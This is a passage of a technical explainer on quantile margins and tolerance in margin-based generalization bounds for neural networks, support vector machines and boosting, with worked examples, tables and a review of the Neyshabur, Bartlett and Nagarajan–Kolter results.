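A quantile margin is hard to interpret without knowing ε and m. Neyshabur and colleagues plot results for the 5th percentile. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 networks. For the measures that need a margin, they used the 10th percentile over the entire training set, which they call "a robust surrogate for the minimum". Zhu and colleagues use the same formula but recommend q of at least 0.9. At least 90% of the examples then have margins at or below the quantile margin, so it describes the examples that the network classifies most confidently.

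A report should also state whether the margins come from logits or softmax probabilities. With two labels, a reader can convert between the two quantiles, because the quantile of the softmax margins is tanh(M(k)/2), where M(k) is the quantile of the logit margins. No such formula exists for three or more labels, because an example with a larger logit margin than another can have a smaller softmax margin.

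Data augmentation also makes the quantile margin ambiguous. Developers often train on randomly cropped, shifted or mirrored copies of each image, so each example has many possible margins. Using the original images gives one margin per example and a repeatable result, while random copies give a slightly different result each time, usually a lower one if the copies are harder to classify.

The stopping rule affects the quantile margin because margins keep growing during training. Where zero training error was possible, Neyshabur and colleagues trained until the cross-entropy loss fell below 0.0001. This alone implies a large quantile margin. An example with margin M has a loss of at least log(1 + e^(−M)), and a fraction ε of the examples have margins of at most M(k), so the average loss is at least ε log(1 + e^(−M(k))). If the average loss over the training set, measured in test mode, is 0.0001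 and ε is 0.05, M(k) must be at least 6.2. For the minimum of 10,000 margins, the same argument gives a lower bound of only −0.5, so the loss threshold does not guarantee that every example is classified correctly.

### Resistance to altered examples

The quantile margin has an exact lower bound when a limited number of examples are bad. If the margins of j examples change in any way, with j less than k, the new quantile margin is at least the old M(k − j).

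To prove this, let t be the old M(k − j). At most k − j − 1 old margins are strictly below t. Changing j examples can add at most j to that number, so at most k − 1 new margins are strictly below t. The k-th smallest new margin is therefore at least t.

A similar count gives an upper limit when k + j is at most m. At least k + j examples had old margins at or below M(k + j), and at least k of those examples are unchanged, so the new quantile margin is at most the old M(k + j).

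In the 20-point example, k is 2, so changing one example can move the quantile margin no lower than −4.0 and no higher than 1.5. Correcting the mislabelled image moved it to 1.5. Lowering any other example's margin to −40 would move it to −4.0, which would then be the second smallest margin. The limits are much narrower for larger training sets. With 10,000 margins that follow the normal distribution above and ε = 0.05, k is 500 and the quantile margin is about 5.07. Changing 100 examples can move it no lower than the old 400th smallest margin, about 4.75, and no higher than the old 600th, about 5.34.

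Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point. Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, describe it as the largest amount of contamination at which an estimate still gives information about the uncontaminated data. For downward changes to the quantile margin, that amount is k − 1 examples, or just under a fraction ε of the data. Changing k examples can make the quantile margin arbitrarily low.

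The guarantee assumes a fixed network. It covers a wrong label discovered after training, but not the effect of that label on training. If a developer corrects the label and retrains, all m margins may change, so counting examples no longer limits the result.

### Sampling error

If the margins are independent draws from a distribution with density p, and p is positive and continuous at the ε-quantile, the standard error of the quantile margin in a large sample is approximately

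√(ε(1 − ε)/m) / p(quantile).

The numerator is the standard error of a proportion. The share of the sample below the true quantile is ε on average and varies between samples by about √(ε(1 − ε)/m). Dividing by the density converts this variation in share into a variation in margin. If few examples have margins near the quantile, a small difference in share changes the k-th smallest margin by a large amount.

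The table gives the results for 10,000 margins with mean 10 and standard deviation 3.

| Tolerance ε | Rank k | Quantile | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 5.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 6.16 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 10.00 | 0.04 |

For ε = 0.05, the quantile margin falls between 4.96 and 5.17 in nine out of ten samples, while the minimum falls between −3.2 and −0.3 equally often. A smaller tolerance keeps the quantile margin closer to the margins of the worst examples but makes the estimate less precise, and the formula is only a rough approximation when k is as small as 10.

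These errors apply if a developer saves time by measuring a random subset of the training images. For 10,000 images out of 50,000, the standard error is about 11% smaller than in the table, because the subset contains a fifth of the data. The errors also apply to test examples. They don't apply to a quantile margin computed from the whole training set, which is exact for that network and that set. They also don't describe how much the quantile margin would vary if the network were retrained from a different random start, which only repeated training can measure.

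### Other ways to summarize the margins

The mean and the median are the most familiar alternatives. Another is the average of the worst fraction ε of the margins, which here is the mean of M(1) to M(k). In finance, the corresponding average of the largest losses is called the conditional value-at-risk. *Novelty detection on path space* (2025) also lists the names "superquantile" and "expected shortfall". The table compares these summaries on the 20-point example, with ε = 0.1.

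| Summary | Original margins | Worst example corrected to 6.0 | Worst example lowered to −40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −4.0 | 1.2 | −40.0 |
| Average of the worst 10% | −1.4 | 1.35 | −19.4 |
| Quantile margin | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Median | 4.5 | 4.75 | 4.5 |
| Mean | 4.2 | 4.7 | 2.4 |

The median is the most resistant to bad examples, since almost half of the margins can change without pushing it outside the range of the others. But it gives very little information about the difficult examples. If the nine lowest margins all fell to −40, the training error would be 45%, but the median would still be 4.5.

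The mean uses every margin, so a network can raise it by becoming more confident about easy examples while the difficult ones get worse. A single extreme margin can also move the mean by any amount, although its effect is divided by m. In the average of the worst fraction, that effect is divided only by k. This average is never higher than the quantile margin, and it depends on how low the excluded margins are, which the quantile margin ignores. This is useful if the excluded examples are rare but genuine cases, and harmful if they are mislabelled.

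Neyshabur and colleagues also tried other versions of the margin, without specifying them, and saw similar behaviour.

Some researchers have trained classifiers to improve a summary of the margins other than the minimum. Holland (2018), in *Classification using margin pursuit*, describes a method by Zhang and Zhou that raises the mean margin while reducing the variance. Holland's own method uses a compromise between the mean and the median. For a fixed two-label classifier, this compromise is the level γ that minimizes a total penalty over the examples. Each example's penalty grows roughly with the square of the distance between γ and its margin when that distance is small, but only in proportion to the distance when it is large, which limits the influence of outliers. A scale setting determines which distances count as large. With a small enough scale, γ is the median, and as the scale grows,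 γ approaches the mean.

During training, Holland fixes γ in advance and adjusts the classifier so that the typical margin ends up near γ. This also penalizes correctly classified examples whose margins are far above γ, to keep the margins close together. Holland notes that even if the typical margin equals γ, the margins could still be spread widely but evenly on both sides.

### Building the tolerance into training

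The quantile margin describes a network after training. The ν-support vector machine, which Schölkopf, Smola and colleagues (2000) introduced in *New Support Vector Algorithms*, makes a tolerated fraction ν part of the training objective. In its simplest form, it trains the same kind of two-label linear classifier as the hard-margin support vector machine, here with a constant b added to w·x. The hard-margin version requires every margin y(w·x + b) to be at least 1, which is impossible if no line or plane separates the two classes. The ν-version solves

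minimize ½‖w‖² − νρ + (1/m) Σ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ, ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ρ ≥ 0.

Here ρ is a target margin, optimized together with w and b, and ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of it. Raising ρ by a small amount δ reduces the objective by νδ through the second term, but it also increases the shortfall of every example below ρ by δ, which adds δ times the fraction of such examples. Raising ρ therefore lowers the objective as long as that fraction is less than ν. At a solution with ρ above zero, at most a fraction ν of the examples have margins strictly below ρ, and at least a fraction ν have margins at or below it, so ρ is a ν-quantile of the classifier's training margins. If νm is not a whole number, ρ equals the quantile margin with ε = ν. Otherwise ρ can be anywhere from M(k) to M(k + 1).

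Schölkopf and colleagues prove a closely related result from the form of the solution, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. Each coefficient αᵢ is between 0 and 1/m, and if ρ is positive, the coefficients add up to ν. Every example with a margin below ρ has the largest coefficient, 1/m, so there can be at most νm such examples. Since no coefficient exceeds 1/m, at least νm examples must have positive coefficients, which makes them support vectors. With 1,000 examples and ν = 0.05, at most 50 examples have margins below ρ and at least 50 are support vectors.

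The older way to tolerate errors fixes the target margin at 1 and multiplies the total shortfall by a constant C. Schölkopf and colleagues show that if the ν-version gives a positive ρ, the older version produces the same classifier when C = 1/ρ and the shortfalls are averaged over the examples. A developer can choose ν as a fraction of the data, which is an advantage over C, which has no such direct meaning. But not every fraction is possible, because the coefficients of each class must sum to ν/2. With 100 positive and 900 negative examples, ν can be at most 0.2.

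Training with this method balances a high average over the worst fraction ν of the margins against small weights, and yields the quantile margin ρ as a by-product rather than improving it directly. Kanamori and colleagues explain that, for a fixed classifier and the best choice of ρ, the last two terms of the objective sum to −ν times this average. In the 20-point example with ν = 0.1, any ρ from 1.2 to 1.5 gives the lowest sum, 0.14, which is −0.1 × (−1.4).

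This makes the method less resistant to outliers than the word "tolerated" suggests. Schölkopf and colleagues attribute some resistance to the penalty's linear growth, but Kanamori and colleagues call the standard support vector machine "extremely fragile" because the penalty has no upper limit. The formula for w reflects both points. An example's coefficient stays at 1/m however far the example falls short of ρ, but it multiplies the input xᵢ, so a mislabelled example with very large input values can still have a large effect on w.

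Kanamori and colleagues therefore study a version that removes a fraction μ of the examples, with μ smaller than ν. For a given classifier, it discards the μm lowest margins and averages the remaining ones up to rank νm. In the 20-point example, μ = 0.05 and ν = 0.15 would discard −4.0 and average 1.2 and 1.5. If μm is one less than νm, the average contains only M(νm), so the method improves the quantile margin directly. They prove that the breakdown point equals μ if μ and ν satisfy certain inequalities, and is lower otherwise. However, the optimization problem is no longer convex, so the algorithm may stop at a solution that is not the best one, whereas solvers for the standard support vector machine can reliably reach the best objective value.

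## How the tolerance enters a generalization bound

A generalization bound is a proven upper limit on a classifier's error rate on new data. Margin bounds add two main quantities: the fraction of training examples whose margin is at most some level γ, and a penalty that shrinks as γ grows. That fraction is the tolerance ε, so choosing a tolerance adds ε to the bound. The penalty compares γ with the size of the network's weights, because a logit margin is hard to interpret without knowing their scale.

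### Rescaling the weights

In a ReLU network with d layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies every margin by c^d without changing any prediction. The table shows a three-layer network before and after doubling its weights.

| | Original weights | Doubled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Norms of the three layers | 3, 2, 5 | 6, 4, 10 |
| Product of the squared norms | 900 | 57,600 |
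| Quantile margin | 1.5 | 12 |
| Squared quantile margin | 2.25 | 144 |
| Product divided by squared margin | 400 | 400 |

The product and the squared margin both rise by a factor of 64, so their ratio does not change. The ratio also stays the same for any other norm that doubles when the weights double. Normalizing divides all of a network's margins by the same number, so the normalized quantile margin is the quantile margin divided by that number.

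*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound that left out the size of the weights would be false. Suppose the penalty were K/(γ√m), with K the same for all weights. We could take any network that fits its training data and scale up its weights until the margins were large enough to bring the bound close to zero. We could do this even for a network trained on random labels, which can do no better than guess on new data.

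### Four norms to divide by the margin

In 2017, Neyshabur and colleagues considered four measures, each with the squared quantile margin in the denominator. In the table, hᵢ is the number of units in layer i, w is a single weight, and a path is a chain of connections from an input to an output. The last column gives the numerator, without the constants and the factors hᵢ, for a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. Each input connects to one hidden unit, with weights 3 and 1, and each hidden unit connects to one output, with weights 2 and 1.

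| Measure | What the norm is | Numerator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm | Square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights (Frobenius norm), multiplied across layers | ∏ 4‖Wᵢ‖²_F | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| ℓ1-path norm | Product of the absolute weights along each path, summed over paths | (Σ ∏ 2·abs(w))² | (6 + 1)² = 49 |
| ℓ2-path norm | Product of the squared weights along each path, summed over paths | Σ ∏ 4hᵢw² | 36 + 1 = 37 |
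| Spectral norm | The most by which a layer's weights can stretch any input, multiplied across layers | ∏ hᵢ‖Wᵢ‖₂² | 9 × 4 = 36 |

These ratios are capacities: they are proportional to the number of training examples needed before the training error reliably estimates the test error. The corresponding term in an error bound is √(capacity/m), which is a norm divided by γ√m.

The two path norms have the advantage of staying the same when we rescale a ReLU unit's weights without changing the function the network computes. We can do this by multiplying the weights entering the unit by 4 and dividing the weights leaving it by 4. For the first hidden unit in the example, both path norms are unchanged because the product along its path is still 12 × 0.5 = 6, but the ℓ2 numerator rises from 50 to 181 and the spectral numerator from 36 to 144. Under the ℓ2 and spectral norms, the normalized margin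 therefore depends partly on how training happened to distribute the weights between layers.

### The standard margin bound

Suppose the training examples and the new examples are independent draws from the same distribution, and fix a margin γ > 0 in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every network in the class satisfies

error on new data ≤ L̂(γ) + C/(γ√m) + confidence term.

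L̂(γ) is the margin loss, the fraction of training examples whose prediction margin is at most γ. It counts every training error and every correct prediction with a margin of at most γ. C measures the size of the weights and inputs, so C/γ is a norm divided by a margin. The confidence term allows for an unrepresentative training set. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017), it is 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), or about 0.02 for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01.

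The factor 1/γ enters when the proof replaces the error count with a smoother quantity, the ramp loss. An example's ramp loss is 1 if its margin is zero or negative, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to γ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. The average ramp loss therefore lies between the error rate and the margin loss. A tiny change in the logits can turn a correct prediction into an error, but it changes the ramp loss only slightly, by at most 1/γ times the change in the margin. If γ is large, networks with similar logits have nearly the same ramp loss, so the class contains fewer networks with meaningfully different losses. Bartlett and colleagues measure this variety by the Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the best-fitting member of the class can match random plus and minus signs assigned to the training examples. A class that can match random signs well can also fit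 chance patterns in the training set.

### The price of a tolerance

The margin loss converts a margin to a fraction of the examples, and the quantile margin does the inverse. In the earlier example, two of the 20 margins are at most 1.2, so L̂(1.2) is 0.1, and the quantile margin for ε = 0.1 is 1.2. Without ties, the margin loss at the quantile margin is k/m, which is ε rounded up to a multiple of 1/m.

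Writing γ_ε for the quantile margin and inserting it into the bound gives roughly

error on new data ≤ ε + C/(γ_ε√m) + confidence term.

Raising ε increases the first term and lowers the second by increasing γ_ε. The table shows this trade-off for normally distributed margins with mean 10 and standard deviation 3, with C/√m set to 0.5 and the confidence term left out.

| Tolerance ε | Quantile margin γ_ε | Penalty 0.5/γ_ε | Sum |
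|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.73 | 0.686 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 3.02 | 0.166 | 0.18 |
| 0.033 | 4.48 | 0.111 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 5.07 | 0.099 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 6.16 | 0.081 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 10.00 | 0.050 | 0.55 |

Going from 1% to 5% adds 0.04 to the first term and subtracts 0.067 from the second. Going from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 and subtracts only 0.017. The sum is lowest at about 3.3%, but the curve is flat around that point, and any tolerance from 1% to 10% gives a sum below 0.19. Very small tolerances give much larger sums because the quantile margin approaches zero. With the hard margin, a network that classified every example correctly, but one with a margin of only 0.1, would have a penalty of 0.5/0.1 = 5, which is useless as a limit on an error rate.

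*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, 2014) describes the examples counted in the first term as those on which the learner "gives up". Each one adds 1/m to the term, however low its margin. With m = 10,000 examples, ignoring a mislabelled image adds 0.0001 whether its margin is −1 or −1,000, so a bound of this kind is as resistant to outliers as the quantile margin.

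The best tolerance depends on the amount of data. If the number of examples rises by a factor of 100 while C and the distribution of margins stay the same, C/√m falls to 0.05. The lowest sum is then about 0.026, at a tolerance of about 0.75%. A tolerance of 5% gives a sum of 0.060, which more data cannot bring below 0.05. A tolerance of 5% is therefore reasonable for a bound of 15% but too high for a bound of 2%.

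### Choosing the margin after seeing the data

The bound above requires γ to be fixed in advance, but the quantile margin γ_ε depends on the training set even if ε is fixed. For each γ, the bound fails on some training sets, and these can differ from one γ to another. Someone who looks at the data first might therefore pick a γ whose bound fails on that data. For example, if 20 bounds each fail with probability 0.05, and no two fail together, then one of them always fails.

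The usual remedy is to fix a grid of values for γ, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, and divide δ among them. The chance that any of the bounds fails is then at most δ. If the quantile margin is 5.07, we use the bound for γ = 4. Lowering γ from 5.07 to 4 can't raise the margin loss, but it raises the penalty by a factor of 5.07/4, or about 1.27. On a doubling grid, this factor is always below 2.

Bartlett and colleagues use a doubling grid that covers every positive γ. The grid raises the constant in their penalty from 72 to 144 and adds ln(2m/γ) to ln(1/δ) in the confidence term. For 50,000 examples, γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, the confidence term rises from 0.020 to 0.035. Because C also depends on the trained network, they need similar grids for the norms of the weights and the data, which add more logarithms.

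Doubling is convenient for proofs, but a finer grid often gives a lower bound. Covering margins from 0.1 to 100 takes 11 values with doubling and 74 with steps of 10%. Dividing δ equally among the values adds 2.4 to ln(1/δ) for the doubling grid and 4.3 for the finer grid. The finer grid's confidence term is slightly larger, but that grid can inflate the penalty by at most 10%.

Once the bound holds for every γ, we can also choose the γ that gives the lowest total, which is useful to a developer who wants the best guarantee for one network. For comparing several networks, a fixed ε works better. If the networks have the same number of training examples, the first term is then identical for all of them, and C/γ_ε ranks them by the main part of the bound. This is why Neyshabur and colleagues could plot norms divided by margins without including ε. If each network uses its own best tolerance,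 the first terms differ, so C/γ alone no longer gives the ranking.

### Bounds for voting classifiers

The trade-off between ε and γ is older than its use for neural networks. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, proved it for weighted votes of base classifiers, whose margins lie between −1 and 1. Let H be a finite set of possible base classifiers and |H| their number. With probability at least 1 − δ, every weighted vote and every θ > 0 satisfy

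error on new data ≤ L̂(θ) + O( √( (ln m · ln|H| / θ² + ln(1/δ)) / m ) ),

where O(·) hides a constant factor. The number of base classifiers in the vote does not appear, so adding more of them does not in itself raise the bound.

The proof replaces the full vote with a small one, the unweighted average of N base classifiers drawn at random with probability equal to their weights. On a given example, the small vote's margin is lower than the full vote's by θ/2 or more with probability at most e^(−Nθ²/8). If the full vote has a margin of at least θ, the small vote therefore usually has a margin of at least θ/2. There are at most |H|^N small votes, few enough to bound the error of all of them at once. A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 requires about 300 draws for a margin of 0.5 and about 7,400 for a margin of 0.1. Votes with large margins are simpler in the sense that fewer draws are enough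 to approximate them, however many classifiers they contain. The proof must also cover every value of θ, but an average of N votes takes only a limited number of values, so a grid of N + 1 points is enough.

In one experiment by Schapire and colleagues, AdaBoost combined decision trees to recognize letters. By round 5, the training error had reached zero, but about 7.7% of the training margins were still below 0.5. By round 100, all of them were above 0.5. The test error fell from 8.4% in round 5 to 3.1% in round 1,000. The bound accounts for the direction of this change, but Schapire and colleagues called their bounds too loose for practical quantitative predictions.

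The trade-off also suggests an algorithm whose settings are a tolerance and a target margin. Cheamanunkul and colleagues tested two such boosting algorithms, BrownBoost and RobustBoost, on artificial data after flipping 20% of the labels at random. With a tolerance of 0.18, just below the noise rate, both misclassified 34% of the training examples, judged by the true labels. With a tolerance of 0.22, just above it, they misclassified none. The target margin was zero in these runs, so the results are evidence about the tolerance only.

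Breiman questioned the margin explanation partly because he had proved a bound for the minimum margin that was sharper than this one. If θ is the minimum margin, the margin loss just below θ is zero, and Breiman's penalty shrinks like (ln m)/m instead of √((ln m)/m). Gao and Zhou connected the two results with a bound for the k-th smallest margin. If θ = M(k) is larger than √(8/|H|), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

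error on new data ≤ ln|H|/m + KL⁻¹( (k − 1)/m ; q/m ),

where

q = (8 ln(2|H|)/θ²) · ln(2m²/ln|H|) + ln|H| + ln(m/δ).

The function KL⁻¹(a; u) gives roughly the highest true rate that is plausible after observing a rate of a. Formally, it is the smallest w, no less than a, for which a ln(a/w) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − w)) is at least u. The observed rate is (k − 1)/m because k − 1 examples have margins below M(k), assuming no ties. The m in ln(m/δ) makes the bound hold for every possible rank at once, so we can use the k that gives the lowest bound.

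For k = 1, KL⁻¹(0; u) is 1 − e^(−u), which is at most u, so the bound shrinks like (ln m)/m, as Breiman's does. For a larger tolerance, the excess over ε behaves more like the square root of q/m. With q/m = 0.01, KL⁻¹ gives 0.010 for a tolerance of 0, 0.031 for 1% and 0.087 for 5%. A simpler square-root bound adds 0.071 to each tolerance, giving 0.071, 0.081 and 0.121, so the improvement is largest for small tolerances. A higher k also increases θ and so reduces q, which is the reason for tolerating examples with margins below θ.

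The constants are large, so the bound is useful only with many examples. For a million possible base classifiers, a minimum margin of 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 54% with 10,000 examples, which is no better than guessing between two labels. With a million examples, it is 1.2%.

Gao and Zhou also proved a bound in terms of the same quantities as the 1998 result:

error on new data ≤ 2/m + min over θ of [ L̂(θ) + (7μ + 3√(3μ))/(3m) + √(3μ L̂(θ)/m) ],

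with μ = (8/θ²) ln m · ln(2|H|) + ln(2|H|/δ). Here L̂(θ) counts only margins strictly below θ. The square-root term contains the margin loss, so it disappears when no example falls below θ. Under mild conditions, this bound is sharper than Breiman's, which removes the theoretical reason for preferring the minimum.

Gao and Zhou also warned against relying on the average margin alone. In a simple example, three voting classifiers have the same average margin but error rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 0, so a bound based only on the average can't distinguish them. Their bound that uses the average margin therefore also includes the margin loss.

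Another approach measures how far the low-margin examples fall short instead of counting them. Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini proved such a bound in *Robust Bounds on Generalization from the Margin Distribution* for linear classifiers with weight vectors of length at most 1. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound is (R² + D²)/(mγ²), where R is the largest length of an input and D² is the sum of the squared shortfalls below γ. With γ = 5, an example with a margin of 4 adds 1/25 to D²/γ², and an example with a margin of −10 adds 225/25 = 9. The margin loss counts each as one example. The sum of squared shortfalls therefore penalizes near misses less and mislabelled examples much more. It is also easier to minimize, since minimizing the number of training errors is computationally intractable in general.

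*Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (2019) describes the k-th margin bound as the strongest margin bound for voting up to that time. In *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020) note that this bound is nearly the best possible for some data distributions, but find that it does not explain the performance of modern gradient boosting, which chooses each new base classifier to reduce the remaining loss. They prove a more refined margin bound that does explain it.

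### Spectral-norm bounds for neural networks

For neural networks, C has to account for every layer. Bartlett and colleagues use the spectral complexity

R = ( ∏ ‖Aᵢ‖ ) · ( Σ ( ‖Aᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖ )^(2/3) )^(3/2),

where Aᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i and ‖Aᵢ‖ its spectral norm. This form assumes activations that never stretch distances, such as ReLU. The product is the standard upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The second factor measures how far each layer is from a reference matrix Mᵢ chosen before training, which can be zero. The norm with the subscript 2,1 adds up the lengths of the weight vectors entering each unit. Ignoring logarithms, the penalty is ‖X‖R/(γm), where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of all training inputs. Since ‖X‖ grows like √m, this has the form C/(γ√m).

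Dividing each prediction margin by R‖X‖/m gives the normalized margins. If one network has a smaller fraction of its normalized margins below every level than another, its bound is lower for every γ, apart from the logarithmic terms, so we can compare the two without choosing a tolerance. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on true and random labels had similar distributions of raw margins, but normalizing the margins separated the distributions.

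Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar result by adding random noise to the weights. If the noise changes each logit by less than γ/4, it changes each margin by less than γ/2, so an example with a margin above γ keeps a margin above γ/2 and is still classified correctly. The noise a network can withstand is proportional to γ and falls as the spectral norms rise. A network that withstands more noise needs less precise weights, which reduces the penalty in the PAC-Bayesian bound. The proof is simpler than that of Bartlett and colleagues, but the final version of their bound is always at least as strong, up to logarithmic factors.

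Neither bound gives useful numbers for ordinary networks. This follows from the constants in the paper by Bartlett and colleagues, whose penalty for a γ fixed in advance is

72 · ln(2W) · ln(m) · ‖X‖R/(γm),

where W is the largest layer width. Suppose the reference matrices are zero and all inputs have length r, so ‖X‖ = r√m. No margin can then exceed √2 · r · ∏‖Aᵢ‖, and a γ above every margin would make the margin loss 1. The second factor of R is at least d^(3/2), because the 2,1 norm of a layer is never smaller than its spectral norm. The penalty is therefore at least

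72 · ln(2W) · ln(m) · d^(3/2) / √(2m).

For five layers of width 1,000 and 50,000 examples, this is 209. It stays above 1 until the training set contains about ten billion examples. No choice of ε can lower it, since the calculation already uses the largest possible γ.

Some bounds for neural networks are informative. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro point to a PAC-Bayesian bound that Dziugaite and Roy evaluated numerically in 2017. It was below 1 and much tighter than either spectral bound. But it applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random for each prediction, not to the single network that training produced.

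### The objection to uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that the problem is more fundamental than large constants. They trained five-layer networks on between 128 and 32,768 examples from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and stopped when 99% of the examples had margins of at least 10. This held the tolerance at 1% and brought the quantile margin to about 10 in every run, so only C/√m could change the bound.

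The test error fell roughly like m^(−0.43), by a factor of about 11 over the whole range. The two spectral bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68, by a factor of more than 40, to values in the tens or hundreds of thousands. C grew faster than √m, mainly because the product of the spectral norms grew about as fast as m itself. The bounds don't even rank these networks correctly, since the networks with higher bounds had lower test errors. Larger values of γ did not remove the problem. However, the experiment used one example per training step, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

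Nagarajan and Kolter traced the failure to uniform convergence, on which these proofs rely. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training error and true error for every classifier in a class at once, on all training sets except a collection with probability δ. They constructed a case in which no such bound works, even if the class contains only the classifiers that training produces.

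In this case, each input has D coordinates of random noise and a few signal coordinates that reveal its label. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step. With 100 examples and D = 1,000,000, the contributions to the margin are approximately as follows.

| | From the signal | From the noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 0.3 | 4 |
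| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The noise contributes 32 on a training example because the classifier has memorized that example's noise. New noise is almost unrelated to the memorized noise, so the classifier gets nearly every new example right. But it gets every training example wrong if we reverse that example's noise.

Reversed noise is as likely as the original noise, so the reversed training set is as probable as the real one. To avoid all such pairs, a uniform convergence bound would have to exclude one training set from each pair, and the excluded sets would make up half of the total probability. If δ is at most 1/4, some pair remains. The bound must then hold for a classifier whose true error is near 0 but whose measured error on one of the training sets is 1, so the bound can't be much below 1. Nagarajan and Kolter proved the same for the ramp loss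 used in margin bounds.

The tolerance doesn't help here either, because all the training margins are near 36 and ignoring the lowest few hardly changes γ. The standard penalty for linear classifiers is 2r‖w‖/(γ√m), where r is the length of the inputs and m is the number of training examples. Here the penalty is about 1.9 for any m, because ‖w‖ grows like √m.

A real two-layer network, trained to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1, behaved similarly. Its test error fell as the training set grew, but it misclassified every training point after the points were moved to the other sphere and their labels were switched.

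Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument covers bounds on the difference between true and training error in both directions, while a guarantee only needs to limit how far the true error exceeds the training error. They answer that existing one-sided PAC-Bayesian bounds have the same problem. They also acknowledge that their results do not settle whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with an explicit penalty on the weights.

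Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, showed that margins can still guarantee good performance where uniform convergence fails. They studied a similar linear problem and a two-layer network. In both, the number of input dimensions exceeds the number of training examples by at least a constant factor. If the signal is strong enough, every classifier whose minimum margin is close to the largest achievable value has almost no error on new data, but a classifier with half that margin may fail completely. A penalty proportional to 1/γ can't capture this, because halving γ only doubles the penalty. Glasgow and colleagues also ruled out one-sided uniform bounds in these settings, assuming the bound must work for a whole family of data distributions.

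In these two problems, generalization depends on how close the margin comes to the largest achievable one, which a norm-over-margin measure does not capture. The result also concerns the minimum margin on data without wrong labels, so it does not carry over directly to a quantile margin on noisy data. Glasgow and colleagues describe a different reply by Negrea and colleagues, who apply uniform convergence to a simpler substitute for the trained classifier. In the linear example, a natural substitute is the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero, which has few weights and a small bound. One must then show that the original classifier performs about as well as the substitute, and uniform convergence cannot show this because of the noise-reversed training set.

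## When changing the tolerance changes the comparison

Of two networks, the one with the larger quantile margin at a tolerance of ε = 0.1 may have the smaller one at ε = 0.01. But Neyshabur and colleagues reported that the "qualitative and relative nature" of their own experimental results was "almost unaffected" by reasonable values of ε, such as those between 0.001 and 0.1.

The claim is about rankings and trends. The values of the complexity measures do change with the tolerance, because a larger tolerance usually gives a larger margin and therefore a smaller ratio of norm to margin. Neyshabur and colleagues use the 5th percentile in all their plots, and neither the paper nor its appendix reports results for a second value of ε. Readers therefore have to judge the claim by how easily a different tolerance could have reversed the paper's comparisons.

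### The 2017 experiments

Neyshabur and colleagues trained a version of VGG, a standard image network, with eight convolutional layers and two fully connected ones on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. For each subset, they trained one network on the true labels and another on random labels, both to zero training error. Batch normalization makes the size of a layer's weights hard to interpret, so they rewrote each network as an equivalent one without it. They then computed the four norms described earlier and divided each by the squared quantile margin.

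They expected networks trained on random labels to have higher complexity, and the difference to widen with more data. Complexity should grow almost in proportion to the number of examples when the labels are random, because the network has to memorize each one, whereas true labels follow a pattern, so fitting more of them should need little extra complexity. All four measures were higher for random labels, and the difference grew with the size of the subset. The growth rates differed most clearly for the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ2-path norm.

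In another experiment, Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks that all fitted the same 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. They made some of the networks do much worse on new images by adding a "confusion set" of randomly labelled images to the training data. Test error rose with the size of the confusion set, and they concluded that the norm-based measures could predict which networks would generalize better.

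This result might depend on which images the margin covers. The paper uses "training set" for the 10,000 correctly labelled images, so the margin probably leaves out the confusion set. If it covered both, the tolerance would matter more. For example, a confusion set of 1,000 images would make up 9% of the total. If those images had the lowest margins, the 5th percentile would be the margin of a randomly labelled image, and the 10th percentile would be the margin of a correctly labelled one.

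In the last experiment, Neyshabur and colleagues trained two-layer networks on MNIST with more and more hidden units. Thirty-two hidden units were enough to fit the training data, but the test error continued to fall as the networks grew, so a good complexity measure should also continue to fall. All four measures did so up to 128 hidden units, but none explained the improvement beyond that.

| Measure, divided by the squared margin | Behaviour in wider networks |
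|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm | Rises beyond 128 hidden units |
| ℓ1-path norm | Rises beyond 128 hidden units |
| ℓ2-path norm | Roughly follows the test error as plotted, but not after including the number of hidden units |
| Spectral norm | Rises somewhat beyond 512 hidden units, and also omits the number of hidden units |

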